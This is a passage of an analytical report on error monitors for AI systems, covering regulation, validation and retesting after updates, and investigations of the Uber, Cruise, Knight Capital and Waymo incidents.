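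The 2026 amendments also affect error predictors. The text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines "safety component" to include any part of a product or AI system intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A monitor sold to warn radiologists about missed bleeds seems to fit this definition, while one sold purely for quality control would not, unless its failure would endanger people. A safety component is not automatically high-risk, since that also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. Still, a company that advertises its monitor as protection for patients should expect closer regulation than one that advertises it as a convenience.

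These duties don't require a second model. A developer could meet the oversight requirement with clear instructions, a visible confidence score and a button that stops the system. A hospital would then comply with the law even if its staff rarely noticed the AI's errors.

### Who validates the monitor

A learned error predictor can fail like any other model, so someone has to test it before people rely on it. SR 26-2 describes most clearly who should do this. Reviewers need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to criticise it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. By this standard, the predictor's developer can supply test results but should not be the only judge of them.

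Hospitals could apply the same standard. Luis and colleagues' study is evidence that monitoring at two sites is feasible, but several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. A hospital thinking of buying it would want someone outside the company to repeat the test.

The test also has to use local cases. Mayo first releases a new algorithm to volunteer radiologists, who use it in their normal work, and releases it more widely only if it proves safe and useful. SR 26-2 recommends that banks also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. A local test of an error predictor should record whether each flag was right and what people did after it, so that the hospital or bank can estimate the repair rate r.

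Someone must then be responsible for responding, because a flag on a dashboard that nobody is assigned to check is unlikely to prevent harm. Mayo's tickets go to named IT staff who investigate the cause, and European trading firms must designate who can restart a strategy.

### When the base model changes

Updates are the weak point in all of these arrangements. American manufacturers can have a plan for future changes cleared along with a device, then release those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but if a system continues to learn, it similarly exempts changes that the developer planned and documented from the start. In banking, SR 26-2 ties the frequency of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes, and the OCC's framework suggests a fresh risk assessment after a material change.

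These provisions cover the updated product, but they do not specify what should happen to a monitor that the hospital or bank bought separately, even though the update may have changed which errors remain for it to catch. In Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations, further training improved the driver but made the monitor less effective. A hospital could receive an approved, more accurate version of its brain-bleed detector without realising that its monitor now misses a larger share of the remaining errors.

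Retesting a monitor after an update can take thousands of cases. Suppose the monitor caught 77% of errors before the update, and the hospital wants to measure the new figure to within ten percentage points. It needs a sample of about 68 errors made by the new version. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the hospital would have to check about 3,400 outputs to find that many. Mayo's nerve-fibre algorithm, at 29 runs a week, would take more than two years to produce them. Its body-composition algorithm would take less than three days, but someone would still have to check every output.

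A quicker method is to run the new version on stored cases with known answers before it replaces the old one. The hospital can then count the new version's errors, see which ones the monitor flags, and reset the threshold if necessary. Hospitals that use the same product could pool their cases. The method works only if hospitals have kept the images, the outputs and the confirmed diagnoses. A 30-day retention limit like the one in Luis and colleagues' study would leave very few cases to test on.

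A new version of the monitor likewise needs a test against the current base model. If both change in the same week, nobody will know which caused a change in the number of flags. It is safer to update them one at a time and keep the previous versions available. Until the retest is finished, staff should know that the monitor is unproven on the new version, and should check unflagged outputs as carefully as they would without a monitor.

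## Investigations of accidents and losses

Official investigations can show what happened between a warning and the outcome, which most studies of error predictors leave out. The following cases reveal little about prediction, because no public evidence suggests that any of the systems used a learned error predictor, and one of them, a stock-order router, was not AI.

### Uber, 2018: braking delayed to avoid false alarms

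On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
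| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", and the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
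| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 63 km/h |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it relabelled her, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road.

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Some of these collisions may have followed needless braking, though rear-end collisions have many other causes.

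The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the suppression began. It gave one only 0.2 seconds before impact, while the shortest average takeover time in the studies described earlier was 0.69 seconds. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

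The failure occurred between flagging the danger and acting on it, but removing the one-second delay would not have reduced the impact speed much. By then, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the software allowed, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation using both limits and no delay gives an impact speed of at least 50 km/h.

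The changing labels were a possible earlier warning, because they are the kind of implausible output that the rule-based monitors described earlier check for. The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in just over 40 metres within its own braking limits. Whether a rule based on label changes would have been usable depends on how often labels also changed on harmless trips. Uber later made the software keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

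The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

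### Cruise, 2023: a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged its timelines with those of a separate legal investigation:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
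|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it already moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about six metres |

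The taxi pulled over in an attempt to reach a minimal-risk condition. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software could respond to a collision by pulling over or staying still, depending on the type of impact. The software misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

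A fallback usually has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer, but this advantage shrinks when a system has to choose between fallbacks. Cruise's software needed a correct description of the crash to choose safely. The crash had made that description unreliable because the pedestrian was so close to the car that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her.

The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so no remote worker could have intervened. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should at least need remote approval before it moves. Cruise recalled 950 copies of the driving software and issued an update that, according to the company, would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash.

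A much cruder check limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement, and the software stopped the car when it detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The check detected only that the car was moving abnormally and used no information about pedestrians. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

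Exponent also examined the first impact and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, although the taxi could have avoided her if it had commanded braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Koopman notes that the taxi could have responded earlier. Its forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users.

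News of the dragging also spread slowly inside Cruise. The first company-wide message about it went out at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. In most of that day's meetings with officials, Cruise staff played or tried to play a full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing the full video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

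### Knight Capital, 2012: 97 unread emails

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how an update to this software went wrong:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
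| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails that identify an error |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens; staff have received 97 of these emails |
| After the opening | Senior staff notice large positions building up |
| During the incident | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which spreads the fault |
| About 45 minutes after it began | The orders stop |

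The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function. On the eighth server, the switch still activated the old function, which could no longer register when it had filled an order and so kept sending orders. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders and eventually lost over $460 million.

The lead time was 89 minutes, far longer than in either driving case and long enough to find the fault before trading began. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC found that a procedure for feeding these messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the incident. Such a procedure would also need to separate serious messages from routine ones, or it could cause alarm fatigue.

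Knight's main tool for monitoring risk displayed positions after trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits that users were supposed to enforce. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not block any orders.

The US rule on automatic order checks was already in force, and the SEC found that Knight had violated it. Knight had checks earlier in the process but not enough at the router, the last point before orders reached the exchanges. Simply comparing the orders entering and leaving the router could have exposed the fault, without any estimate of the probability of error.

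The attempted repair made the loss worse because staff had misdiagnosed the cause. They could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure specifying when technicians should do so. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average while the fault continued, so even a short discussion of the cause added substantially to the loss.

### Waymo, 2025: too many requests at once

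On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a surge in requests, and a backlog formed while cars waited in the road.

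Waymo's cars operated fairly well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the problems grew as the blackout continued into the evening. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the peak of the outage. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops rather than cars, and one car could have stopped several times.

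Some of these stops affected emergency services. A company representative told the regulator that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", Axios reports in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA lists at least three cars that did so, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

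The weak point was the cars' reliance on remote operators when they deferred a decision. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. If all of them were working and each request took a minute, they could keep up only while each car averaged fewer than one request every 43 minutes. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when different cars have trouble at different times. In a blackout, every car in the area can meet several dark traffic signals within a few minutes. A single outage can then trigger hundreds of requests, too many for a staff sized for average demand.

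Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving certain cars first. A remote worker who handles each request separately may not see which cars those are.

The software's threshold for requesting help contributed to the stoppage, although Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. Most cars eventually drove on by themselves, which suggests that many of their original plans were sound and the requests were false alarms. The figures can't confirm this, because a remote worker's answer may have changed some of the plans.

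Waymo has since changed when its cars request help. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a company director explains that Waymo can now notify its cars of a regional outage so that they can cross dark intersections without contacting anyone. This should shorten the queue of help requests, but it also removes a human check when intersections are unusually chaotic. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers were correcting the cars' mistakes.

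### New driving cases in November 2026

California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026). Waymo attributed the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

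Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo also paused its San Francisco service during a storm, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. These accounts appeared within days of the events and do not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the hazards or recognised them and responded badly. In both cases, Waymo withdrew its cars from a whole type of road or a whole city. This is a safe fallback when nobody can yet predict individual errors, but it also stops all the trips that would have gone well.

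### Missing medical cases and prevented harms

No public investigation of a medical AI error is as well known or as detailed as these. That is only weak evidence that such errors rarely harm patients, because they are much harder to reconstruct. The NTSB could match each change of label to the car's speed and position. To do the same for a missed brain bleed, an investigator would need the AI's output, any flag, when the radiologist saw each of them, the radiologist's first impression and the patient's later course. The hospital and the vendor may hold different parts of that record, and the radiologist's first impression may never have been recorded.

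Adverse-event reports depend on someone suspecting that the software contributed to the harm. A report that an AI missed a bleed does not show whether the radiologist would have found it without the AI, or whether earlier treatment would have helped. A recall notice can describe a defect and the number of affected products without describing what happened to any patient. Neither kind of record normally includes the number of correct outputs, so a hospital can't use them to calculate an error rate.

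Investigations in every field share a more basic bias because they begin after something has gone wrong. Suppose a monitor prevents nine of every ten crashes that would otherwise happen. Investigators will examine only the tenth, so they will see only cases in which the monitor failed. The nine prevented crashes may go unnoticed or look like ordinary braking.

Hindsight adds to this bias. Investigators know that the woman in Tempe was real and that Knight's emails pointed to a serious fault, but the people who designed or received such warnings had to distinguish them from false alarms. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A fair assessment of Uber's decision to suppress braking would compare the one real emergency with all the false ones on those trips, including any in which sudden braking would have caused a crash.

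Records of harmless events would make that comparison possible. California has taken a small step toward keeping them by defining a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a driverless car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's count of 1,593 therefore includes stops that injured nobody and would not have appeared in a crash report.
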